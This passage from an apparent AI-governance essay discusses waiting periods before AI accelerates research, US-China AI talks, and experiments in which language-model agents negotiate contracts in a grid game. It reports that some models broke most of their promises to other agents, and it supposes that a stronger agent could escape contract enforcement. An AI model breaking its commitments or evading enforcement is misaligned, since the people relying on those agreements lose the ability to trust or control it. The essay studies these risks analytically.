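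Critics think these waits are far too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested them in a model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks Amodei would slow the car to 85.

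The objection that matters most for joint rule is that an American law would not bind China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects calls for a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and AI will bring great benefits.

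The best Chinese open-weight models trail American ones by two or three months, which is about as long as the proposed wait. If only American companies waited, a Chinese company might be using an equally good model for research by the time the American companies started using theirs. China would have less reason to fear a sudden American advantage, but the United States would have a strong reason to repeal the law. If both countries waited, the gap between them might not change much, but each would have more time to respond to what the other was doing.

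The temptation to cheat would grow with the speed of research as well as with the prize. If AI made research ten times as fast, a company that skipped a 60-day wait would gain 600 days of research at the old pace. A wait might survive a hundredfold rise in the prize if inspectors could reliably see which models a company was using, but a voluntary wait probably would not, because each company would expect the others to break it.

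### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to talk and to accept one limit on military use. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks partly because the talks would give Washington some insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

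In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military communications in a crisis.

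Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks together.

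Trump and Xi did not settle their disputes over chips and export controls either, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new limits to strain relations. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

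The promise about human involvement resembles the rule that neither lord of Andorra could use Andorran soldiers against the other. But it is harder to check, because a foreign inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered a decision or just approved what an AI recommended. The promise is also shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, since neither government seems to have wanted to hand such decisions to a machine. Bessent himself said it had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

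Supporters can answer that shallow agreements make deeper ones easier to reach. Patell and Guest argue that diplomacy in general gives governments the contacts they need to negotiate stronger commitments and to notice when a rival is losing confidence in them. The incident channel could be valuable by itself if an AI agent broke into another country's computers and nobody knew whether a government had ordered the attack. It should also survive a hundredfold rise in the prize, because neither side would gain by running it alone, as with the control of flights into Berlin. But such a rise would worsen the dispute over chips, because chips help determine how much of the prize each country can take.

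### Contracts between AI agents

AI agents that act for different owners will also have to share things, and they may be able to write and enforce their own agreements. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this with six language models in a board game. Two copies of the same model cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the square's colour for each step. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. A player that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't get there scores nothing.

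In the main version of the game, players could promise to pay for some of each other's later steps. On average, they failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises. The figure was 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. The most successful kind listed who would pay for which squares, and the game's software made the payments automatically. These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the corner in 79 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. When the players left their contract in ordinary language and another model interpreted it, both reached the corner in only 46 per cent of games. These players tended to assume the contract covered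 everything and turned down further trades they still needed.

On other boards, only one player could reach the corner alone. The software-enforced contract increased the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player could score 70 points alone and the weaker one none, but together they could score 140, so both would have gained from a split of 80 to 60. The models seldom found such deals. When the models could trade points directly, the contracts became much more unequal, and on 39 per cent of these boards only one player was to receive anything from the other.

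These were small, one-off games between identical models, and Wyse and colleagues accept that repeated games or different opponents could change the results. For large stakes, the automatic payments are a bigger limitation. No player could overpower the software, so the experiment shows how models bargain when somebody else enforces the deal. With reliable enforcement, there is no obvious reason why multiplying every score by a hundred should make the contracts fail. But once the stronger side can escape enforcement, it has no reason to obey a contract that helps only the weaker side. The results are more useful as a warning about wording, because if agents misunderstand a vague agreement about coloured squares, they may well do worse with a complicated treaty.

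Faster negotiation may create a separate problem by making an agreement that covers everyone harder to reach. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models parties that can repeatedly sign and cancel binding agreements, and proves that such an agreement lasts once they reach it. They are less certain to reach it when there are more than three of them. The parties to a new agreement share what it adds to their existing position, so a party with an advantage now may want to sign at once, while the others prefer to wait until the advantage has shifted. When each round of diplomacy takes a year, parties lose a lot by waiting. Automated negotiators could make a new offer every few seconds, so each could hold out for better terms and lose almost nothing.

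Heitzig finds that all parties still reach agreement, however patient they are, if each cares less about which all-party deal it gets than about its share of the gain from having one at all. If four states would each gain at least 10 from joint control, and each values its best version only 5 more than its worst, they will agree. They would still agree if all these figures were a hundred times larger. But the proof assumes that agreements are binding and that the parties can make side payments of any size. It doesn't cover a partner that can use the shared AI to escape the agreement.
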